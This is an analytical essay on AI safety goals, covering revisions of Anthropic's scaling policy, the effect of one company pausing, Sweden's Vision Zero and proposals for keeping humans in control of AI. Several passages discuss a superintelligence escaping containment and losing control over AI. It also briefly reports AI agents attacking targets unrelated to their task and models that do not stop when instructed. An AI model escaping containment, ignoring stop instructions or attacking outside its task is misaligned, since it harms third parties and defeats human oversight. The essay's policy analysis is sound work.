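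Later versions kept the same division. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, more power over outside reviews. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the AI research threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

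### When one company pauses

How rivals would react to a pause partly determines whether the old promise was worth keeping. In an invented example, developers A and B have a 1 and a 3 per cent chance, respectively, of causing a catastrophe in the coming year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or 3.97 per cent. If A pauses for the year, it removes its own risk.

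| What happens | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company pauses. | 1% | 3% | 3.97% |
| A pauses, and B takes more care because it has less competition. | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| A pauses, and B carries on as before. | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| A pauses, and B gains A's customers and speeds up. | 0% | 3.97% | 3.97% |
| A pauses, and B speeds up and drops some safeguards. | 0% | 5% | 5% |

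If p_A and p_B are the two original risks, A's pause raises the total risk only if it increases B's risk by more than p_A(1 − p_B). Here that is 0.97 percentage points, so B would have to become about a third more dangerous. If A's risk were 0.1 per cent, B would have to become only about 3 per cent more dangerous. The argument against pausing alone is therefore strongest for a company that is already much safer than its rivals.

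But the old promise required a pause only when Anthropic lacked the safeguards it considered necessary. A company in that position may be no safer than its rival. If A's risk is also 3 per cent, the combined risk is 5.91 per cent, so A's pause increases it only if B's risk nearly doubles. To show that keeping the promise would do harm, Anthropic would have to argue either that its models would be much safer than its rivals' even without those safeguards, or that its rivals would react very strongly to a pause. Its case for version 3.0 includes no estimate of either.

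It is not even clear which way rivals would react to a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, which is a reason not to fall behind. But he also acknowledges, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a pause by the leader might slow its rivals down. A calculation that covers only one year also leaves out later effects. Company A might use the year to build safeguards that make it safer for a decade, or it might lose so many staff and customers that it has no influence afterwards.

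So a pause by one company can raise the total risk, but the argument doesn't show that it usually would. This is a good reason for a company not to commit to pausing in every case, but a much weaker reason for it to expect never to pause.

### Was it ever a commitment?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the development of version 3.0, thinks an unconditional promise to pause was a mistake from the start. AI changes too fast for anyone to know years in advance which promises will be good, and a bad promise can divert people from more useful safety work. Karnofsky also expects that, in the current political climate, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

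Another part of Karnofsky's defence concerns honesty. Under Anthropic's old policy, if the company declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, this gave the company an incentive not to make the declaration. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he admits to having felt the pressure.

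This argument is better than the one about competition, because it doesn't depend on guesses about rivals. It applies to any goal so demanding that people would rather not know whether they have missed it. But removing the penalty is only one remedy. A driver one offence away from losing her licence has a strong incentive to deny that she was speeding, so we have someone else measure her speed. Anthropic could similarly have kept the penalty and let someone else decide when a model had passed the threshold.

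Karnofsky thinks safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The Level 3 safeguards against misuse were hard to build, but people in many departments could see what they had to do. The higher levels were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements they would have made anyway. Version 3.0 therefore introduced a public roadmap of achievable goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one of them in October 2026, almost three months early.

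The critics mostly object to how Anthropic presented the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic and its staff used these commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety.

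Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have kept the old policy merely because it had promised to. Habryka calls the policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but also that people who break promises should answer for it. Habryka says a company that can change its policy whenever its leaders prefer to should describe itself as "intending" to do something, not as "committed" to it.

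Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had once told a critic that the conditions under which the company would pause were "very clear". After the policy was revised, Hubinger explained that he had been describing where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. The distinction is fair, since a goal can be precise without being stable, and the original policy was much more precise than stable. But someone deciding whether to join the company would have wanted to know how stable the policy was as well as how precise.

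A commitment can constrain a company even if the company can later revise it, so the claim that a revisable commitment was never a commitment is too strong if taken literally. A parliament can repeal any law, but repeal takes time and votes, and the law binds people until then. Similarly, Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, and Karnofsky spent about a year pressing for this change. The company also knew that people would criticise it for retreating.

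A promise that a company can revise still has force as long as revising it would hurt the company more than keeping it. A few weeks' delay to finish a safeguard probably hurts a company less than a public retreat, which helps to explain how the old policy could bring about the Level 3 safeguards. A pause of several years would hurt far more than any embarrassment. The old policy therefore did commit Anthropic to small sacrifices, but hardly to a very large one. Mowshowitz goes too far in concluding that Anthropic now has no commitments, only statements of intent, but is right to give little weight to any promise of a long pause.

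The old policy had also allowed exceptions, and Williams and Freund trace how they changed. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under both versions, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals did not match them. Under the third, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

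Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which might mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, although their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative" and they still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

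They also suggest some inexpensive promises that Anthropic could have made, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for releasing any model above a certain level of ability. The company could keep these promises whatever its rivals did, so it can't have left them out because they were unattainable.

Mowshowitz promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence that a company may hold back alone without having promised to. But it is too early to say how long the pause will last or how much it will cost. The pause also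 applies to general release, not development, and Amodei still considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable". Because the decision was voluntary, nobody outside the company could have planned on it.

### Good and bad reasons for changing a goal

People can plan around a goal only if they expect it to last. The philosopher who resolves to submit her paper on Thursday gains nothing from the resolution if she reconsiders the trip to the mountains every morning. A company's security team is unlikely to begin a two-year project to meet a standard it expects management to drop after one year. Each company also has less reason to make sacrifices for a shared goal if it expects the others to abandon it.

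But a goal that nobody is ever allowed to change is dangerous when people know little about the future. *Cautious utopias* (Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg, 2015) proposes setting long-term environmental goals that people believe, without being certain, are achievable and will remain desirable, and adjusting them as desires or circumstances change. This suggests revising a goal when people learn that it is harder or easier to achieve than they thought, or when they come to want it more or less.

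Anthropic's revisions include both. In October 2024, it stopped treating a certain level of ability to replicate and act autonomously as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it no longer believed that models at that level needed them. This was a judgement about whether the safeguards were worth having. In the same revision, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round of tests three days late. Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be true, but the change also made the requirement easier to meet, and an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more.

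A company should drop a goal that is no longer worth achieving. If the goal is still worth achieving but harder than expected, the company should first consider extending the deadline, looking for help, or keeping the goal and admitting that it is behind. Anthropic partly followed this approach by keeping its more demanding standards as recommendations, but no one is obliged to meet them.

Rune Elvik, who compared the road-safety targets of Norwegian counties, has warned that if planners keep revising their targets, the present state eventually becomes the target. Suppose a country has 400 road deaths a year and aims for 200. Each time it fails, it moves the target halfway towards the current figure, first to 300, then to 350. Each revision might look like a realistic adjustment, but after five of them the target is about 394, and the country has almost reached it even though 400 people still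 die on its roads every year.

One safeguard against this is to raise goals when circumstances improve. Slow government action was among Anthropic's reasons for the new policy. According to Amodei, by November 2026 a White House accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's own decision to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of employees. If an unhelpful political climate justified turning some commitments into recommendations, a more helpful one should justify turning some of them back into commitments.

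### The problem of lowering the bar

Any goal can be made attainable by lowering it far enough. A student who cannot score 60 in an exam can aim for 40 instead. The most attainable goal is one that has already been reached, so attainability cannot be the only criterion for a good goal. At the first threshold in the table, Anthropic mainly commits to maintaining safeguards that it already had. Such a promise has some value, particularly when the safeguards cost money, but it requires much less of the company than a promise to build new ones.

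Anthropic was aware of the problem and said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering the goals on its roadmap simply because it has failed to reach them. Yet turning a requirement into a recommendation frees the company from it just as much as redefining it would. The advantage of a recommendation is that it remains published, so anyone can compare it with what the company does.

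Some of Anthropic's other changes were easier to miss. In May 2025, the month it switched on its Level 3 safeguards, it widened the group of insiders whose attacks its Level 3 security did not have to withstand. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. If the model had passed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

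The public may have lost little information through these changes, because Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 requires it to publish wider risk reports every three to six months. But on both occasions a requirement became easier at about the time the company had to meet it, or might soon have had to, so the changes deserve a fuller explanation than most.

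Attainability also can't explain every change. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to share its complete risk reports with all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises complete reports to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted reports to the rest. There may be good security reasons for this change, but Anthropic could always share the reports with its own staff.

The best reply to the objection is that attainability sets only an upper limit on a goal. For a safety goal, the danger should set the lower limit. A company should then aim for at least as much protection as the danger requires, and promise no more than it can deliver. This works well as long as the company can deliver that much protection.

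If a company can't reach a safety goal on its own, choosing a more modest goal doesn't make its product safe. An airline that can't afford to maintain its aircraft properly doesn't solve the problem by adopting a cheaper maintenance schedule. It can ground the aircraft. A worse airline might then take its passengers, which is a reason to consider the consequences carefully, as in the example of the two developers, but not a reason to call the cheaper schedule adequate.

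Anthropic's policy handles this case mainly by requiring disclosure. If the company concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The people outside the company who would bear most of the risk can read the published version but have no vote.

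## The case for goals that may never be fully reached

When no company can provide the protection that a danger calls for, a company or government can promise less, or it can keep that level of protection as its goal and admit that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Philosophers call a goal utopian if it is impossible, or very unlikely, that anyone will fully reach it. Defenders of utopian goals think they can still be useful as long as people can get closer to them.

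### Four objections

Edvardsson Björnberg examines four objections to utopian goals: that they are too imprecise, too far-reaching to guide action, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. She builds a tentative defence of such goals from replies to these objections.

The objection that utopian goals are imprecise is the easiest to answer. Many are vague, such as "a just society", but better wording can fix that. "Nobody should die on the roads" is clear, even though it is probably unreachable.

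The objection that utopian goals are too far-reaching is stronger. Still, a planner can use an unreachable goal to rank her options. If she has money for either a roundabout or a speed camera, she knows that neither will bring road deaths to zero, but she can choose the one that will prevent more of them. This works only if each step towards the goal is an improvement and leads on to the next. A walker who always goes uphill in fog may end up on a small hill, with a valley between her and the mountain.

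A utopian goal could be counterproductive because it discourages people or because it costs too much. Rune Elvik raised the second objection in 1999, warning that eliminating road deaths might use up so much money that more people would die of other causes. This could happen if the money came out of a hospital budget. Elvik's own argument was more general: safety measures that cost more than they return make a country poorer, and people in poorer countries die younger. That reasoning is weak, because what a car maker spends on brakes is income for whoever makes the brakes, and nobody fully understands why people in richer countries live longer.

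Rosencrantz mentions the moral worry that officials could use a goal of zero deaths to justify surveillance of drivers, or to refuse any trade-off between safety and other aims. Something like this seems to have happened in New York, which adopted a zero-deaths policy in 2014. Lee, who studied the city's delivery workers, reports that police confiscated more than 900 electric bikes from immigrant couriers in 2017, although the bikes caused few injuries. An absolute goal gives officials an easy answer to anyone who says they are going too far, though one can blame the police for the confiscations and not the goal.

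Another moral objection is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The philosopher David Estlund accepts this, but argues in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) that a theory of justice may set a standard that no society is ever likely to meet, because meeting it may still be possible. He does not extend this defence to practical proposals, which include policy goals. A parliament might be unwise to adopt zero road deaths as its goal even if no road death is acceptable.

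### Zero as a starting point

The best argument for adopting zero as the goal is that if people set the goal before they compromise, each compromise remains a shortfall that somebody should try to reduce. Governments usually do the reverse with unemployment, working out what rate is compatible with their other aims and making that the goal. But their goal for manslaughter stays at zero, even though every government limits what it spends on the police. No government aims for the economically optimal number of killings.

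Elvebakk, a critic of zero-deaths policies, doubts that aiming for zero changes anything, because people can only do their best, whether they want as few deaths as possible or none at all. This is true of an agent who always does her best, but real organisations stop when they reach the target. If the limit is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a company that reaches it has finished its work, even if it could cheaply halve the risk. Under a goal of zero, the same company would still have work to do.

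### What happened in Sweden

Sweden's Vision Zero, the goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads, is the most thoroughly studied example. According to Tingvall (2023), a first-hand account by one of the policy's originators, it began without a planned process or even a well-developed idea, but the minister of infrastructure accepted it immediately in January 1995. Parliament endorsed it unanimously in October 1997.

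Before Vision Zero, planners mostly tried to prevent accidents, and blamed up to 95 per cent of them on road users. Under Vision Zero, they assume that people will always make mistakes, and design roads and vehicles to make those mistakes survivable. Replacing traffic lights with a roundabout tends to produce more crashes, but at lower speeds, so fewer people die. Seat-belt reminders follow the same approach. When Krafft and colleagues observed 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82.3 per cent wore belts in cars without a reminder and 98.9 per cent in cars with one.

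Because Vision Zero has no deadline, Sweden added interim targets. The first was to cut annual deaths from 540 to 270 by 2007. In 2005 there were still 440, and the country missed the target by a wide margin. Rosencrantz had pointed out that the government could always replace a missed interim target with a weaker one without contradicting the goal of zero.

The government asked for new targets in June 2006, before the first had expired, and the Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008) set out a proposal. Sweden then aimed for no more than 220 deaths and 4,100 serious injuries in 2020. The new limit on deaths was lower than the old one of 270, but it required slower progress, since it meant halving the 2005 figure in fifteen years, whereas the old target had called for a halving in ten. At the old target's pace, deaths would have fallen to about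 110 by 2020, so Rosencrantz's worry was partly justified.

Sweden recorded 223 road deaths in 2019 and 204 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic, so it met the second target for deaths. Deaths then rose to 229 in 2023. The current interim target is 133 by 2030. To meet it, deaths would have to fall by about 7.5 per cent a year from 2023, more than twice the average pace since 1997.

Road deaths in Sweden have thus fallen by more than half under a goal the country has never come close to reaching. As with the numerical targets in other countries, it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to the goal. Some of it is also due to parts of Vision Zero that don't depend on aiming for zero. Building roundabouts, for example, would make just as much sense if the goal were to halve deaths.

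The absolute wording also did not settle who should bear the burden. Everyone in parliament could agree that nobody should die on the roads, but when officials tried to make the designers of the road system legally responsible, the road administrators who would have borne that burden resisted, and the government declined to introduce the responsibility. Every country that keeps its roads open still trades road safety off against other needs, although Eveby and Håkansson write in *Vision Zero* that governments can no longer do so.

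### Does an unreachable goal discourage people?

From the start, some Swedish public bodies called Vision Zero unrealistic. In interviews published in 2005, most of the 20 local politicians questioned considered it important but unrealistic. A few thought it pointless to have a vision that nobody could achieve, while others thought it the only morally acceptable goal. Long, who writes about safety in mining and construction, claims that "zero harm" policies make workers frustrated and cynical by preparing them to fail.

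Some psychological research supports the objection. Locke and Latham found that harder goals improve performance only up to a point, and Rosencrantz cites earlier studies suggesting that people lose the motivation to close the gap between goal and performance when it is very large. Rosencrantz leaves open whether this has happened with Vision Zero.

Defenders reply that a goal only needs to be one people can get closer to. Nobody has shown that Vision Zero discouraged the people who carried it out, and Sweden's results make it unlikely that it strongly discouraged them. But few of those people had zero deaths as their own task. An engineer had to make a particular road safer, which she could finish, and her superiors had interim targets they could reach. The Swedish case therefore supports a utopian goal with attainable sub-goals, but is little evidence about a utopian goal on its own.

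Defenders also mention the "stretch goals" that Jack Welch introduced at General Electric in the early 1980s, which were meant to be ambitious enough to make people find new methods. This example shows that companies use such goals, but not that they work.

AI researchers may be easier to discourage than road engineers. An engineer knows that a central barrier will save lives even if the country never reaches zero road deaths, but a researcher trying to control systems much more capable than any that exist may not know whether her work will help at all. If she can't tell whether she has made partial progress, hearing that it is enough won't reassure her much.

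### Setting a goal before the means exist

People set a realistic goal by choosing one they can reach with the means they have, and they set a purely utopian goal without considering means. Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg propose revisable long-term goals between these two, which they call "cautiously utopian". People set these goals beyond what their present means allow, believing that the means will come.

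Baard (2014), in *Sustainable Goals*, argues that when the danger is great, people should set very ambitious goals, even ones they may never fully reach. Baard reasons that abilities change and that their limits are hard to know in advance, particularly for complex risks. So even if we shouldn't expect people to do what is beyond their abilities, we needn't fit goals to what they can do now. Goals that are too modest may also prevent people from developing new abilities.

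This argument is good when people can safely wait for the means to arrive. Swedish planners in 1997 could not have listed the technology that would save lives in 2020, but they lost nothing by aiming for zero, because the goal didn't make traffic more dangerous. A developer that adopts an ambitious safety goal while building more powerful models, however, is betting that the means of control will arrive before the models that need controlling. Even if the developer calls its goal cautious, whether the bet is reasonable depends on how fast both are coming.

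### A prohibition and a principle

The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this bet by requiring the means of control to come first. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, organised the statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

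The statement has a clear direction, but its other terms need to be more precise. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, whereas Bloomberg describes it as "vastly more capable than humans". A model that narrowly beat the best human at 51 per cent of tasks would satisfy only Hardin's definition. "Development" could mean finishing such a system or trying to build one, and on the second reading companies are already doing what the signatories want to prohibit. The statement also does not specify which body would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support would count as strong. In a poll the institute published alongside the statement, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe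 and controllable.

The goal is not obviously utopian. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed it, says superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists who understand the matter will never agree that superintelligence is safe, and the prohibition will be permanent. The two can work together for now, even though they want different outcomes.

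Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has proposed a more absolute goal. On 30 November 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Burnham would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and listed four guardrails for countries to agree on.

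Burnham made this proposal after a warning from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of the institute's letter, which says, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter also says there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the institute considers current safety methods to have "significant limitations". The British government has therefore adopted a goal that its experts don't know how to reach, as the Swedish parliament did in 1997.

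Like Vision Zero, the principle is clear about direction and extent. But it doesn't define control or specify which humans should have it, so a dictator in full command of a powerful AI system would satisfy the wording. The guardrails could serve as sub-goals, but some are more ready than others.

| Guardrail | A possible sign of progress | What still needs defining |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. | In tests, people notice and stop a larger share of failures. | Whose wishes count, and how many failures are too many |
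| Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly. | More developers report incidents, and do so within fewer days. | What counts as an incident, and how quickly is quickly enough |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. | More developers give outside experts full access. | What happens when the experts object |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. | Criminals carry out fewer attacks with the help of AI. | Who the bad actors are, and who decides |

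The second and third guardrails are the most useful, because countries could make progress on them next year with methods they already have. The first mostly restates the principle. It may also conflict with the second, since a country or company that has promised never to lose control has a reason to hide brief losses of control. The safety researcher Dekker makes the same complaint about zero-accident policies at work, where employees hide injuries to protect the record. The compact would need to reward honest reporting of failures, even though the principle forbids them.

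### If nobody can keep control for ever

Some people think that lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible. One reason is that a system better than every human at most cognitive tasks would probably also be better at finding gaps in its containment, and it would need only one gap to escape. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on containment. It is a weaker objection to making a system that would not try to escape even if it could, though people would then have to know that they had succeeded.

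Another argument, from the theory of computation, is that no perfect test for harmful programs can exist. Suppose a procedure could tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. Applied to a program that carries out some calculation and does harm only if the calculation ends, the procedure would determine whether the calculation ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all calculations. But people don't need a test that works on every program, because they could run only the programs they can verify. The proof doesn't show whether any of those programs would be capable enough to be worth running.

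The word "always" raises a further difficulty. If people have a 1 per cent chance of losing control each year, their chance of keeping it for *t* years is 0.99ᵗ. That is about 37 per cent after a century, and it approaches zero over time, as it would for any fixed yearly risk, however small. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years, the chance of never losing control is about 82 per cent. The argument from time therefore shows that people must keep reducing the risk, not that they are bound to fail.

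Even if one of the arguments for impossibility is sound, Burnham's principle would still be attainable, because people can keep control of all AI systems by never building one that they can't control. Sweden could similarly reach zero road deaths by closing its roads. Both goals are out of reach only because of what people are unwilling to give up. Nobody seriously proposes closing the roads to achieve Vision Zero, because people would lose too much and partial success has clear benefits. They would lose much less by going without superintelligence, since nobody depends on it yet. So if lasting control is impossible, the principle is still rational, but it becomes a prohibition much like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence.

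*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control partly in terms of attainability: people have it if they can choose goals that are within plausible reach but not certain to come about anyway, and can then reliably achieve them. On this view, people can have control without commanding every machine, as long as they can reliably get what they want, such as a dependable supply of food.

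On this definition, aiming only at the impossible is a way of losing control. Chin and colleagues list getting caught in a loop of unobtainable goals among the ways people lose part of their ability to set goals. Burnham's principle may still fit the definition even if lasting control of AI is out of reach, because they also allow higher goals to be vague and lower goals to serve them. For example, a government could aim for permanent control in principle and still have a goal it can reach in practice, such as full incident reporting by a certain date.

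The definition also makes control a matter of degree. A country might lose its ability to keep financial markets stable while still governing itself, and different groups can have different amounts of control over the same thing. This supports the case for utopian goals, because people can approach a state that comes in degrees. But it changes what Burnham's principle is about, because people could keep a good deal of control in this sense over their food and friendships while having none over some AI systems. They could also lose that control through AI far weaker than a superintelligence.

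### Many deaths or one disaster

Vision Zero works as a goal partly because road deaths are common. With 200 deaths a year, chance alone typically moves the figure by about 14 in either direction. An improvement of 5 per cent a year is too small to notice after one year, but after five years it means about 45 fewer deaths a year, which planners can recognise as progress. They can also investigate each crash and change the road where it happened.

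A permanent loss of control over AI might happen only once, and perhaps nobody would be able to learn from it afterwards. Suppose that safety work cuts the yearly risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster rises from 82 to 90 per cent, so the most likely result in both cases is that no disaster happens. People would need about 300 years without a disaster, with unchanged technology, to be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the yearly risk was no higher than 1 per cent.

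The goal remains approachable because halving the chance of a catastrophe is still worth a great deal. But it loses evaluability, because people can't measure progress by counting catastrophes. They have to rely on tests, theory and smaller failures, such as a model that doesn't stop when instructed. Smaller failures are useful evidence only if they have the same causes as the large one. A nuclear power station can have dry floors and careful welders and still be close to a meltdown. Even for roads, annual statistics show little about the risk of a bridge collapse or tunnel fire.

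Despite these differences, AI policy could borrow Vision Zero's focus on making failures survivable. Swedish planners accepted that crashes would happen and tried to make sure people survived them, rather than trying to prevent every crash. "Humans must always retain control" leaves no room for a survivable failure. A closer equivalent would be that no failure of an AI system should ever do damage that people can't reverse. Developers could then work on limiting what a system can reach, keeping backups, and making sure that someone can switch it off, and they could practise on failures that do little harm. The goal would still be utopian, but it would give developers many more chances to check their progress.

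### When getting closer makes things worse

The defence of utopian goals assumes that getting closer to them is an improvement, but it may not be. In their 1956 theory of the second best, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one of the conditions for an ideal economy can't be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily make the economy better. Suppose that a monopoly's factory pollutes a river, but the monopoly keeps its prices high and therefore sells little. Breaking up the monopoly removes one fault, but it also lowers prices and so increases sales. If nobody can control the pollution, the river gets dirtier and people may be worse off.

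AI safety could go wrong in the same way. Suppose 100 organisations let a model act on its own, and in each of them it has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The developer aims to reduce that chance to zero but gets only halfway. The model now seems safer, so more organisations use it.

| What happens | Organisations using the model | Yearly risk from each | Total yearly risk |
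|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does no safety work. | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| It gets halfway, and use stays the same. | 100 | 1 in 20,000 | about 0.5% |
| It gets halfway, and use triples. | 300 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1.5% |
| It reaches the goal, and use grows tenfold. | 1,000 | zero | zero |

In the third row, the developer has made real progress towards its goal, but the world is more dangerous than if it had done nothing. If safety work removes a fraction *f* of the risk from each user, the total risk rises when use grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *f*). Doubling use cancels the benefit of removing half the risk per user, and a tenfold increase cancels the benefit of removing 90 per cent.

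Lipsey and Lancaster proved that half-measures can backfire, but neither their proof nor this example shows that they usually do. Whether a half-measure backfires depends on how much more people use a model when it becomes safer. For a popular product, the increase could be small, because customers would have bought it anyway. It is likely to be largest where fear of an accident is the main thing holding people back, as it might be for a hospital or an army deciding whether to let a model act without supervision.

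The users in the example also don't pay for the risk they impose on everyone else, and this is the condition that can't be satisfied. If they did pay, fewer would adopt a model that was only half safe. Without a way to make them pay, a developer or regulator can state the goal in terms of total risk, so that tripling the number of users counts as a step backwards. They can also limit use until the safety work is complete. In this example, a cap of 200 organisations would ensure that a developer who got halfway had not increased the total risk.

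## The case for leaving goals vague

Andy Burnham's principle of human control and the Statement on Superintelligence both leave important terms undefined. People sometimes leave such gaps on purpose, though advocates of precise thresholds see them as faults. People setting a goal may need support from others who disagree about the details, may not yet know enough to choose the details well, or may trust those who will carry out the goal to work them out. These reasons depend on different facts, so one may justify leaving a particular goal vague even if the others do not.

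### Agreement before detail

Chun and Rainey (2005), who study public administration, observe that clearer goals often seem "managerially sound" but "politically irrational" in the public sector. Every detail gives somebody a reason to vote against a goal, so a parliament that insists on settling all the details first may end up with no goal. Politicians also have a less respectable reason to be vague, since their opponents can't easily show that they have failed to meet a vague goal.

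The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that people who disagree about aims can often agree on a policy. In his example, liberals and conservatives in the United States Congress both supported extending old-age insurance. The liberals wanted a stronger welfare system, while the conservatives hoped that unions would stop demanding private pensions. If they had needed to agree on the purpose first, they might never have passed the law. But the law was definite enough for officials to pay pensions under it, so the example supports vagueness about a policy's purpose more than vagueness about its content.

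The political argument also works only if somebody returns to the details and agreeing on them is easier by then. Agreement was no easier in Sweden, where the unanimous vote for Vision Zero did not settle who was legally responsible for safe roads.

### The pacing letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July by employees of frontier AI companies, is a good test. It asks the United States government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the employees wanted tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The letter eventually had 1,386 signatures.

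Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects comments from signatories who wanted different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. A third OpenAI signatory opposes stopping, and a fourth thinks the world may soon want an indefinite ban. They could all sign because they all wanted the tools to exist.

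Mowshowitz calls the letter's wording "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approves, because a blunter letter would have won fewer signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objects to the phrase "address emerging risks". An ordinary reader may take it to mean that today's models sometimes break into other companies' computers, while a signatory may have meant that future models could wipe everyone out. The phrase fits both, but a government that accepts only the milder reading will probably build much weaker tools.

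OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and more detailed proposals soon followed. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm that they are safe, without halting training. Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he outlined a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier.

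The political argument predicts this order of events, though the letter may not have caused it. Amodei said he wrote in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the company Hugging Face. At the least, the name for his proposal came from the letter.

The speed limit shows what people gain when someone specifies the details. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones to improve later models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.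 If it kept the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland would expect delays of about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work. He expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run to delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime.

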